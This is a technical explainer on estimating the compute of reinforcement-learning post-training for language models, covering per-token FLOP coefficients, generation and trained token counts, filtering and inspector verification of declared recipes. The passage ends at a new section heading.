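# Estimating the compute of reinforcement-learning post-training from a declared recipe

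## What does the 6ND rule count, and what does it miss in reinforcement learning?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers of large language models seldom publish the total, so outsiders estimate it, most often with the rule of thumb 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model trains on.

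Researchers devised the 6ND rule for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides post-training, which comes afterwards, into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning trains it to give answers that people prefer, usually with a second model judging the answers in place of people. Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Much of preference fine-tuning also uses RL. Under RL the model generates its own training text, so the D in 6ND is no longer a single number.

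### Where the six comes from

A language model consists mostly of matrices, whose entries are its parameters. To process one token, a chip multiplies each entry by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running sum. A forward pass, which computes a prediction from the input, therefore takes 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for that research group's database of AI models, gives the equivalent figure for a fully connected layer from A neurons to B neurons, which has A × B parameters and takes 2 × A × B FLOP per token. Some sources count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which halves every total. Epoch AI counts them as two because chip makers usually state their speeds that way.

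Learning also takes a backward pass, which computes how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. For each matrix, this pass does two multiplications, each as large as the forward one. One gives the gradient for the matrix's entries, and the other gives the gradient for its inputs, which is used to compute the gradients in the layer below. Together they add 4N operations per token to the forward pass's 2N, so training on D tokens takes 6ND operations. Each update also adjusts every parameter once, but in pre-training an update covers so many tokens that this adds almost no compute per token.

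In one of its worked examples, Epoch AI counts the training compute of the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and gets 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP for 7.5 billion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 6.9 × 10^18, about 1% lower, if N is the number of parameters in the model's matrices, about 154 million. This N excludes the embedding tables, because the chip looks up their values without multiplying. The rule would be less accurate for longer sequences than for the ones in this example, which average only 20 tokens. Attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, adds work that grows with the length of the text and that N does not reflect.

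For a modern case, take DeepSeek-V3, the base model from which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1. About 37 billion of its parameters take part in processing any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A 2025 Epoch AI analysis of how far reasoning training can scale uses a rounded figure of 3 × 10^24 for the same model. The calculation is simple because every token passes through one model, once forward and once backward, and the developer knows the number of tokens before the run starts.

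### One step of reinforcement learning

Engineers call the model being trained the policy. An RL step begins by drawing prompts, such as mathematics problems, from a training set. The standard set-up in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) draws 48 prompts per step, and the policy makes 16 attempts at each. An attempt, including any tool calls and their results, is called a rollout, so each step yields 768 rollouts. Each rollout can contain up to 14,336 tokens of reasoning and solution. Generating them requires only forward passes, at about 2N FLOP per token. If every rollout reached its limit, the policy would write 11 million tokens, and a policy with 8 billion parameters would use 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP before its weights were updated.

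A program may then score the response by comparing its final answer with a known solution or by running the policy's code against tests. When no program can check the response, developers use a reward model or a judge. A reward model reads the response and outputs a number. A judge is a language model that writes an assessment, and software extracts the score from it.

The system then turns scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. The two common algorithms estimate the expected reward differently, which affects how much compute they use. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses the average reward across all rollouts for the same prompt. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. A correct rollout then has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, before GRPO rescales both by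 the spread of the group. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and the critic needs its own forward and backward passes.

The update is the last part of the step. The training chips run the rollouts forward and backward through the policy, which takes 6N FLOP per token, and adjust the weights to make the tokens of better-than-expected rollouts more likely and the others less likely. They then send the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next step begins. In the example above, training once on all 11 million tokens would take 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP. Generation brings the total for the step to 7.0 × 10^17 FLOP, of which 6ND counts three quarters.

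### Where the rule fails

The three-quarters figure is a favorable case because it assumes that the policy trains on every token it generates and that no other model runs. Some RL research still uses the 6ND rule. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6N FLOPs for each token processed in a step and has no separate term for generation.

In practice, developers discard much of what the policy generates. If all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) ran several RL systems on coding tasks. In a run with the open model GLM-5, an average of 55% of the problems were so easy that every rollout passed. In another run, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, some rollouts took far longer than others, so the system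 launched more than it needed and dropped the unfinished ones once it had enough, discarding 60% of those it started. That run used 192 chips for generation and 64 for training.

Two token counts could therefore serve as D. Generation tokens (T_gen) are all the tokens the policy reads or writes while producing rollouts. Trained tokens (T_train) are the tokens that go through an update, counted once per update. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of stopping unpromising agent rollouts early, logged T_gen exactly and counted T_train directly. In its baseline runs with an 8-billion-parameter policy, generation took 89% of the policy's operations and training took 11%. At 2N operations per generation token and 6N per trained token, the policy processed roughly 24 generation tokens for each trained token. Using T_train as D in 6ND would therefore give 11% of the true figure, while using T_gen would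 give 2.7 times the true figure.

Critics, reward models and judges add compute, and so does the reference model that many recipes run. This is a frozen copy of the policy that reads the rollouts so that the software can penalise the policy for drifting away from it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that in a large production run, rollouts took 43.8% of the RL cost, training 43.5% and the grader 12.7%. An estimate that ignored the grader would therefore leave out about an eighth of the cost. Shares of operations need not match these shares of cost, because generation usually keeps chips less busy than training does. Each step of that run produced about 25,000 rollouts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, against 768 much shorter ones in the set-up of Khatri and colleagues.

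Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, splits GRPO's compute along the same lines, into rollouts, policy updates and feedback. In its simplest form the extended rule reads

C_RL ≈ 2N × T_gen + 6N × T_train + C_other

where C_other covers every model besides the policy, and any extra passes of the policy itself. How many such passes there are depends on the algorithm and its implementation, which is why published coefficients for RL range from 6 upwards.

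### How large RL has become

These errors hardly mattered when RL was a tiny share of total compute. According to public figures that Epoch AI gathered in 2025, Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which is roughly 10^23 FLOP and under 1% of the pre-training compute of the model it started from. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with RL for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per rollout, this is 460 million tokens and less than 0.01% of pre-training compute. Epoch AI used plain 6ND for that estimate. Counting the generation pass would raise it by a third, which would still be negligible next to pre-training.

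RL's share of training compute was already growing. Khatri and colleagues put the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also report that RL compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

By early 2026, post-training had used more compute than pre-training for at least one product, Composer 1.5 from the AI coding company Cursor, according to *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a summary of the release by the marketing agency Digital Applied. Cursor built Composer 1.5 by scaling up RL twentyfold on the same pre-trained model as its predecessor. Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* describes a Cursor graphic that attributes about 85% of the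 total compute to Cursor's own further training and RL. RL alone accounts for less than that, since Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes continued pre-training. The same post mentions rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Company-wide figures are consistent with this. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pre-training falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and the shares cover everything the two companies run, so they do not give a ratio for any one model. There is some reason to expect the shift to last, because in the experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to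 Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget.

Several of these comparisons use chip-hours, but a chip usually performs fewer operations in an hour of RL than in an hour of pre-training. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that the counted operations use 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20% in RL. With those ranges, R1-Zero's 3.75% of chip-hours could be about 0.5% to 5% of the operations. Counting operations from the recipe avoids this conversion.

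### Who needs the estimate

Some laws attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. A regulator applying such a law has to know whether RL put a model over the threshold when pre-training alone did not. This question seldom arose when RL was 1% of total training compute, but when RL is near or above half, it can double a model's compute after pre-training ends.

Researchers need to count operations to compare methods fairly, because the number of rollouts can mislead. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and never runs a backward pass. GRPO used 19,200 rollouts and evolution strategies used 90,000, but GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations because its rollouts were longer and each token took five times as much compute. The choice between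 PPO and GRPO also depends on compute. In *To Critic or Not to Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found over more than 1,200 training runs that PPO's critic can be worth its extra compute when the budget is small, and that GRPO can match PPO with less training compute when the budget is large.

Suppose a developer has agreed to account for the work its chips do, and gives an inspector a declared recipe stating the model, algorithm, steps, batch sizes, lengths and reward sources for training it has run or will run. The inspector converts the recipe into FLOP and compares the result with what the chips delivered. For a run with the proportions of *Divergent Paths*, applying 6ND to the trained tokens would leave almost nine tenths of an honest developer's compute unexplained. If the inspector applied it to the generation tokens instead, the estimate would be 2.7 times the compute the declared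 run used, and the developer could hide an undeclared run 1.7 times the size of the declared one.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives a detailed recipe. The policy has 35 billion active parameters. It first generates 16 rollouts for each problem, and the system drops the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them succeed. Problems that pass get the full 128 rollouts and go through a second filter, which keeps those with a success rate of 10% to 80%. The system also discards any rollout whose generating policy is more than eight weight updates out of date. Rewards come from running code, from trained reward models or from judges.

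With these settings, if half of all problems failed the early check, the rejects would add an eighth to the generation needed for the other half. Without the check, they would double it. The number of tokens also depends on the number of steps, how many problems pass, and how long the rollouts are. Microsoft AI raised the length limit in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but a limit is a poor estimate of the average length. When Chen and colleagues trained a model under a 128,000-token limit, only 3 to 8% of the samples reached it.

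## How many operations does each token of a rollout cost?

Generating a token once takes 2N FLOP and training on it once takes 6N, for a total of 8N. The number in front of N, the per-token coefficient, is 6 in pre-training. In RL it depends on how many other times the system runs the token through the policy or a model of similar size. A full count can reach 12 for GRPO and 20 for PPO even if the system trains on each token only once. Recent papers have used 6, 8, 10 and 14, and the choice does not always follow from the recipe.

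### The passes in one training step

The policy generates a rollout one token at a time. Inference software stores what the attention layers computed for earlier tokens, so the policy processes each token only once, at about 2N FLOP. Tokens it processes but doesn't generate, such as the prompt and tool-call results, also take about 2N FLOP each.

The update then needs its own forward pass, because a backward pass uses the intermediate results of every layer, called activations, and inference software discards most of these as it runs. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an inference engine generates each sequence and a training engine then processes it again from the start.

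GRPO and PPO often need another forward pass because their training objectives contain a ratio. For each token, this is the probability under the current policy divided by the probability under the policy that generated the rollout. If the probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio is 1.25. The objective multiplies the token's advantage by this ratio, with a cap that keeps one batch from moving the policy too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* sets the cap at 1.2, so a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its ratio passes 1.2.

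The current probability comes from the update's own forward pass. The old one is available from the inference engine, which computed it to pick the token. But inference and training software do the arithmetic slightly differently, and Khatri and colleagues report that RL is highly sensitive to the mismatch, because it directly affects the ratio. Many systems avoid the problem by running the finished rollouts through the training software before the first update and recording the probabilities there. This pass takes 2N operations per token.

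A drift penalty adds another 2N operations per token. Measuring how far the policy has drifted requires the probability of each token under the reference model, which has as many parameters as the policy. The strength of the penalty doesn't change this number, because the reference model processes as many tokens at a strength of 0.001 as at 0.1.

PPO adds a critic, which is often a language model about the size of the policy, with an output layer that predicts reward instead of the next token. Training a critic of that size takes 6N operations per token, the same as training the policy. PPO also uses the critic's predictions to compute advantages, and implementations commonly get them from a separate forward pass, which takes another 2N. A critic as large as the policy can therefore use as much compute as generation and the policy update together. A smaller critic uses proportionally less,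 so a PPO recipe has to include the critic's size.

### The general formula

With these passes written out, the extended rule becomes

C_RL ≈ 2N × T_gen + 2N × k × T + 6N × T_train + C_help

N is the number of active parameters in the policy, and T_gen and T_train are its generation tokens and trained tokens, as before. The other symbols are:

- T is the number of tokens in the rollouts that reach the trainer. Each token counts once.
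- k is the number of extra forward passes over those tokens: one if the system recomputes the old policy's probabilities, plus one if it runs a reference model.
- C_help is the compute of all other models: the critic, reward models and judges. A critic with N_c parameters adds 2N_c × T for its predictions and 6N_c × T_train for its updates.

If the system trains on everything it generates for E epochs, all three token counts follow from the number of tokens generated, and the coefficient is 2 + 2k + 6E, where k is the number of extra passes. For one epoch, this gives 8, 10 or 12 for zero, one or two extra passes. These passes need to run only once per batch, regardless of the number of epochs, because the old policy and the reference model stay fixed while the system trains on that batch. A critic of equal size adds 2 + 6E to the coefficient.

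The terms have to stay separate because some tokens incur only part of the cost. LUFFY, one of the methods that Limozin and colleagues compare, mixes existing solutions from a stronger model into GRPO. For each problem, the policy writes seven rollouts with an average of 2,200 tokens, and the eighth is a ready-made solution of about 4,200 tokens. The policy generates 15,400 tokens but trains on 19,600. With 7 billion parameters and no extra passes, one problem takes

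(2 × 15,400 + 6 × 19,600) × 7 × 10^9 ≈ 1.04 × 10^15 FLOP

Over 500 steps of 128 problems each, this comes to 6.65 × 10^19 FLOP, which is the total that Limozin and colleagues report.

### Why published coefficients differ

The lowest coefficient is 6N for GRPO, from *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes helping small models by giving them parts of an expert's solution as hints. It counts one forward and one backward pass per rollout. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares RL with evolution strategies, which train without a backward pass. It puts GRPO at four times the compute of a forward pass and PPO at seven times, or 8N and 14N.

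The table breaks each estimate into passes, in units of N FLOP per token. Zhang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues count only one forward pass of the policy, which the table lists under the update. The last two rows show what the count would be if a system ran every pass separately and trained for one epoch.

| Estimate | Generation | Old policy's probabilities | Reference model | Policy update | Critic | Coefficient |
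|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO | – | – | – | 6 | – | 6 |
| Limozin and colleagues, GRPO | 2 | – | – | 6 | – | 8 |
| Zheng and colleagues, GRPO | – | – | 2 | 6 | – | 8 |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, GRPO | 2 | – | 2 | 6 | – | 10 |
| Zheng and colleagues, PPO | – | – | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Every pass, GRPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | – | 12 |
| Every pass, PPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 20 |

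Some of the differences come from the recipes themselves. Limozin and colleagues removed the drift penalty, so they were right to leave out the reference model. But the gap between 6 and 10 comes almost entirely from what each estimate counts. Zhang and colleagues and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* both ran GRPO in the same software framework, with 256 prompts per batch, 8 rollouts per prompt and a drift penalty of 0.001, but only the second paper's estimate includes the generation pass and the reference model.

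The recipes differ in how many updates they make per batch, which affects compute and makes the lower estimate look worse. The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* make one update per batch. The policy has not changed since it generated the rollouts, so the update's own forward pass supplies both probabilities in the ratio. A coefficient of 10 is then complete, unless the software runs the extra pass anyway. Zhang and colleagues split each batch into four parts and update after each one. By the second update the policy has changed, so the old probabilities have to be stored or recomputed. If the software recomputes them, the full coefficient is 12, twice the published one.

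The two coefficients are both 8 by coincidence. Limozin and colleagues count generation but not a reference model, while Zheng and colleagues count a reference model but not separate generation. For a GRPO run without a drift penalty, Limozin's method gives 8 and Zheng's gives 6. With a penalty, Limozin's gives 10 and Zheng's gives 8.

An omitted pass often does little harm when researchers compare two similar methods. Zhang and colleagues report that BREAD reaches the accuracy of the best baseline with about 75% less compute, mostly because it needs a quarter of the training steps. Adding the missing passes to both sides would barely change that percentage. (For the extra rollouts that BREAD generates while searching for a suitable hint, they charge 4N per token, although they put a forward pass at 2N, so this part of the estimate is too high.)

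Omitting generation matters more when the methods being compared use different passes. Zheng and colleagues compared evolution strategies, using 32 altered copies of a model per prompt at 2N per token, with GRPO, using 8 rollouts per prompt at 8N per token. Both total 64N, so they treat the two budgets as equal if the rollouts have the same length. Counting generation separately raises GRPO's total to 80N, which means evolution strategies use a fifth less compute.

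The coefficient also affects estimates of RL's share of a model's training compute. For the 20-million-parameter chess model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL made up as much as 32% of total compute in the most efficient allocations. The same run without a reference model would have had a coefficient of 8 and an RL share of 27%.

### Which lines of the recipe settle the coefficient

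An outsider who knows only that a run used GRPO can't tell whether each token took 8, 10, 12 or more operations per parameter. The number depends on three details of the recipe.

The number of operations per token depends partly on whether the recipe includes a drift penalty. Khatri and colleagues leave it out, following reports on large runs by the AI companies Mistral and MiniMax. Smaller academic runs often keep it, as the examples above show, so when a recipe doesn't mention the penalty, an estimator cannot safely assume that it was used or that it was left out.

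Developers can also limit drift by mixing ordinary training text into RL, as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* to preserve the model's earlier abilities. In their experiments with mathematics problems, mixing achieved a better combination of mathematical performance and retained knowledge than any drift penalty they tried. At the largest share they tested, about 5% of the training tokens, the added text adds roughly 0.3N FLOP per rollout token, compared with 2N for a reference model. The text counts toward T_train but not T_gen, because the policy did not generate it.

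The number of epochs has the largest effect. Each additional epoch adds 6N per token, so a coefficient of 12 rises to 18 with two epochs and to 30 with four. With PPO and an equal-sized critic, the second epoch adds 12N.

Readers can easily confuse epochs with updates. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues generated rollouts for 384 prompts at a time and made eight updates from them, each using a different set of 48 prompts. The policy trained on every rollout once, so the coefficient stayed at 8. A reader who mistook the eight updates for eight epochs would get a coefficient of 50, more than six times the correct value. A recipe that gives only "updates per batch" is therefore ambiguous, and the developer needs to state how many times the policy trains on each rollout.

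The operation count also depends on where the old probabilities come from. The system that Khatri and colleagues eventually chose is asynchronous: generation and training run at the same time, without waiting for each other. After each update, the trainer sends the new weights to the generators, which use them to continue their unfinished rollouts. Parts of the same rollout may therefore come from different versions of the policy, so no single version could reproduce the rollout's probabilities. Khatri and colleagues put the generator's probabilities directly into the ratio, which saves the 2N operations per token needed to recompute them.

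Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both kinds of software reduced the mismatch between them. This raised the training method's estimated performance ceiling from a pass rate of 0.52 to 0.61. The change makes each operation in that layer more precise without changing the number of operations.

After a weight update, their generators also keep the attention results computed with the old weights. A system that recomputed those results with the new weights would process the unfinished rollout again, at 2N operations for every token written so far. Generation would then take more than 2N operations per token, and the excess would depend on how often new weights arrive.

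Song and colleagues avoid the question by using an objective with no ratio. Their system, which is also asynchronous, multiplies the log-probability of each token by a weight that depends on the reward. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 4 and the others get 0. The software needs neither the old policy's probabilities nor a reference model, so a token that the policy generates once and trains on once takes 8N operations.

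The word "asynchronous" in a recipe is only a hint about the coefficient, because an asynchronous system can still recompute probabilities and a synchronous one can reuse them. An explicit statement of where the probabilities come from is better evidence.

### Work that the formula leaves out

The formula counts the operations that the algorithm requires. Chips usually perform more than that, and activation recomputation is one of the main reasons.

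Training takes much more memory than generation. Zheng and colleagues needed 8.4 gigabytes to run a model with 4 billion parameters, 59 gigabytes to train it with GRPO and 89 gigabytes to train it with PPO. Part of the extra memory holds activations, which the backward pass needs and which grow with the length of the rollout. To save memory, many training systems keep the activations at only a few points in the network and recompute the others from the nearest saved point during the backward pass.

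A system that recomputes all activations during the update repeats the whole forward pass, which adds 2N operations for each trained token. This raises the update from 6N to 8N, and the total per token from 8N to 10N or from 12N to 14N. Systems that recompute only some layers add less. How much a system recomputes depends on how much memory its chips have, so two developers could follow the same recipe and perform different numbers of operations. This is a good reason to leave recomputation out of the standard count. An inspector who compares a recipe with readings from the chips still has to allow for it, because it can add up to a quarter to the formula's total when that total is 8N per token.

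Padding also adds work. Chips process several sequences at once, and simple software stores them in a rectangular grid, with filler tokens after each shorter sequence. Four rollouts of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens contain 24,000 tokens in total, but a grid wide enough for the longest has 48,000 positions. If the chip runs every position through the model and then ignores the results for the filler, the update takes twice as many operations as the formula gives. The problem is worse in RL than in pre-training because rollouts vary widely in length.

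Developers can avoid most padding by packing, or placing several short sequences one after another in the same row. Song and colleagues do this in pre-training, with rows of 2,048 tokens. The usual convention is to count only real tokens, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses the padded length for supervised fine-tuning and the actual length for RL. Both choices are defensible, but adding the two figures understates RL's share relative to fine-tuning, because only the fine-tuning figure includes padding.

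Running time gives a rough check on how much work an operation count has missed. Zheng and colleagues ran GRPO and evolution strategies on the same four chips. On their longest Sudoku tasks, GRPO took 19.0 hours for an estimated 10.9 × 10^18 FLOP, and evolution strategies took 9.4 hours for an estimated 9.4 × 10^18 FLOP. GRPO therefore took about 1.7 times as long per counted operation. One would expect it to take less time, because evolution strategies spend nearly all their time on generation, which usually keeps chips less busy than training does.

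If GRPO's coefficient were 12 instead of 8, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 1.2, so missing passes could explain much of it. Recomputation and padding could also contribute, as could time spent waiting or moving weights between the two engines, which adds no counted operations. The running times alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

### Phi-4-reasoning with different coefficients

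Epoch AI's estimate for Phi-4-reasoning assumes 10,000 tokens per rollout, so the run's 90 × 64 × 8 = 46,080 rollouts come to about 461 million tokens. Multiplying by the policy's 14 billion parameters gives 6.45 × 10^18, and multiplying that by the number of operations per parameter per token gives the total compute. The totals below assume one epoch of training on every rollout and no compute for helper models.

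| Coefficient | Passes included | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Policy update only | 3.9 × 10^19 |
| 8 | Update and generation | 5.2 × 10^19 |
| 10 | Also the reference model or the old policy's probabilities | 6.5 × 10^19 |
| 12 | Also both of these | 7.7 × 10^19 |

Epoch AI used 6 and rounded the result to 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Since the policy had to generate its rollouts before training on them, 8 is the lowest sensible coefficient under these assumptions. Choosing between 8, 10 and 12 requires knowing whether Microsoft used a drift penalty and whether its software recomputed the old probabilities.

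Even the highest of these totals is under 0.02% of pre-training compute. Epoch AI also put the RL stage at less than 10^20 FLOP, which is a tighter bound. If Microsoft had trained on each rollout twice and used a reference model, the coefficient would be 16 and the total would be just over 10^20.

Rollout length is at least as uncertain as the coefficient. Epoch AI took its figure of 10,000 tokens from the visual midpoint of a graph in Microsoft's report, and noted that this may not be the actual average. If the true mean was 15,000 tokens, a coefficient of 8 would give 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, the same total as a coefficient of 12 with 10,000 tokens.

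## How many tokens does a run generate, and how many does it train on?

In the simplest RL run, one product gives both token counts:

tokens ≈ steps × prompts per step × samples per prompt × mean response length

For example, 1,000 steps with 48 prompts per step, 16 samples per prompt and a mean response of 6,000 tokens come to 4.6 billion tokens. T_gen and T_train are both close to that number if the prompts are short, each sample is a single response, and the policy trains on every response once.

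Few large runs are this simple. Developers discard some rollouts and reuse others, and a policy acting as an agent may process the same text many times. Even the product is easy to get wrong, because "step" and "batch" mean different things in different recipes, and few recipes include the mean length.

### Steps, batches and samples

A "step" can mean one update of the weights or one round of generation. In the set-up of Khatri and colleagues with eight updates per round, 1,000 updates take 125 rounds, so counting each update as a round would overestimate the tokens eightfold. In *Divergent Paths*, each batch has 20 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and the trainer makes two updates from it. The 50 batches contain 16,000 rollouts, but multiplying the 100 updates by the batch size would give 32,000.

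"Batch size" can refer to prompts or to rollouts. Khatri and colleagues give their standard batch as 768 rollouts and the batch of their largest run as 2,048 prompts. At 16 samples per prompt, the larger batch would be 32,768 rollouts per step, 43 times the standard batch. But in their introduction they describe the larger batches as 2.5 times the standard size, which is close to 2,048 rollouts.

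The reported chip-hours don't show which reading is right. About 1,000 steps of a standard run took 1,500 chip-hours, or 7 chip-seconds per rollout. The largest run took 100,000 chip-hours for 7,400 steps, which is 24 chip-seconds per rollout if the smaller rollout count is right and 1.5 if the larger one is. Longer responses than in the standard run could explain 24, and fuller use of the chips could explain 1.5. Stating the total number of rollouts would have removed this factor of 16 from the uncertainty.

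"Epoch" also has two meanings. It can mean another pass over existing rollouts or another pass over the prompts. A pass over the prompts adds generation as well as training, because the policy attempts every problem again. One pass over the 52,000 training prompts used by Khatri and colleagues, with 16 samples per prompt, produces 832,000 new rollouts.

The number of samples per prompt varies widely: 8 for Phi-4-reasoning, 16 for Khatri and colleagues, and 128 for MAI-Thinking-1. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for the best number at each compute budget. Its RL runs used about 120,000 chip-hours across three models, with 8 to 2,048 samples per prompt and 32 to 1,024 prompts per step. It compares settings that have the same total number of rollouts.

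The best number of samples rose with the budget and then levelled off. On problems the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and larger numbers, up to 2,048, brought no further gain. On problems the model solved at most 6% of the time, it levelled off earlier, because large groups use many rollouts on problems that never yield a correct answer. The best number also fell from 512 to 256 when the problem set had 500 problems instead of 6,000.

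With small groups, the model improved quickly at first but then stalled. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute part of this to interference, in which learning one problem undoes progress on another. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

An outsider has no safe default when a recipe omits the number of samples per prompt. Assuming 16 when the developer used 512 would make the estimate 32 times too low. Defaults taken from small academic runs are also likely to be too low for large runs, since the best number grows with the budget. If the recipe gives the total number of rollouts per step, an outsider can count rollouts without knowing how they are split between prompts and samples. The split still affects how many rollouts the developer discards and how often the policy processes each prompt.

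### The mean length

Recipes usually state a maximum response length because developers choose it in advance, whereas the mean length depends on what the policy writes. Khatri and colleagues set a limit of 14,336 tokens, including 12,288 for reasoning. When a rollout uses up its reasoning tokens, the software inserts a phrase that ends the reasoning, and the policy then writes its answer.

The baseline method of Khatri and colleagues became unstable once the software cut off more than 10% of rollouts. Suppose 10% of rollouts reach the 14,336-token limit and the others average 5,000 tokens. The mean is then 5,934 tokens, so an estimate based on the limit would be 2.4 times too high. An estimate based on the median would be too low because the median ignores how long the longest rollouts are, and in this example the longest 10% contain 24% of the tokens.

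The mean solution length also changes during training. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* that a model tends to write longer solutions as it gets better at its problems. If the mean rises steadily from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, the average over the run is 8,000. An estimate based on the first steps would be half the true total, and one based on the last steps would be 50% too high.

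This drift is why Cheng, Xie and colleagues measure budgets in rollouts. They argue that nobody can reliably predict the number of tokens before a run. When they later converted their results to tokens, they found almost the same pattern, with a nearly constant number of tokens per rollout. A developer can easily convert rollouts to tokens for a finished run by using the mean tokens per rollout from its logs, but must forecast that mean for a planned run, and it may be the least certain factor in the product.

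### Rollouts that the policy never trains on

Khatri and colleagues drop groups with uniform rewards, which give GRPO no learning signal, and train on a smaller batch. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, also drops them but generates rollouts for more prompts until the batch is full. A recipe might describe either method as "filtering", but the first reduces training compute while the second increases generation compute. The table shows one step with a batch of 768 rollouts when half of all groups have uniform rewards. It assumes that all rollouts have the same length and that the policy trains on each remaining rollout once.

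| Treatment of uniform groups | Rollouts generated | Rollouts trained on | Operations, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 768 | 768 | 1.00 |
| Drop them | 768 | 384 | 0.63 |
| Drop them and refill the batch | 1,536 | 768 | 1.25 |

With either kind of filter, the policy generates two tokens for each one it trains on, but a run that refills takes twice as many operations as one that drops. An estimate therefore needs either T_gen or T_train as well as their ratio.

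The share of uniform groups depends on how hard the problems are and how many samples each one gets. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all G attempts get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem it solves 90% of the time, that probability is 43% with 8 samples, 19% with 16 and 0.1% with 64. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, it is 85% with 16 samples and still 28% with 128.

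The share also changes as the policy improves and its problems become easy, so a filter rate measured in the first week of a run may be wrong for the last week. To limit the waste from easy problems, Khatri and colleagues permanently remove a problem once the policy has solved it in at least 90% of attempts.

Systems also abandon rollouts before they finish. In the Qwen3 coding run mentioned earlier, the system dropped 60% of the rollouts it had started because they took too long. These rollouts probably accounted for more than 60% of the tokens generated, because if rollouts start together and progress at the same speed, every unfinished one has generated at least as many tokens as any finished one.

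Other rollouts only measure progress. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues tested the policy on 1,000 held-out prompts with 16 attempts each. That is 16,000 test rollouts for every 76,800 used in training, so testing added about 21% to generation. If each training token takes 8N operations, the tests add about 5% to the run's total compute.

Some generated tokens never become part of a rollout. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass. The policy keeps the tokens before the first one that differs from what it would have generated and discards the rest. This method produces the same text as ordinary decoding. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues used it to build a system that generates text 2.0 to 2.4 times faster on average than common systems.

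The policy uses operations to check even the guesses it rejects. If it checks four guesses for every three it keeps, generation takes a third more operations than the response length implies. The system of Cheng, Zhou and colleagues runs several draft methods in parallel for the slowest rollouts, and the policy has to check the guesses from each method. A developer can therefore finish a run sooner while using more operations. An inspector who compares an operation count with chip readings has to allow for these extra operations, as with activation recomputation.

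### Rollouts from earlier steps or earlier runs

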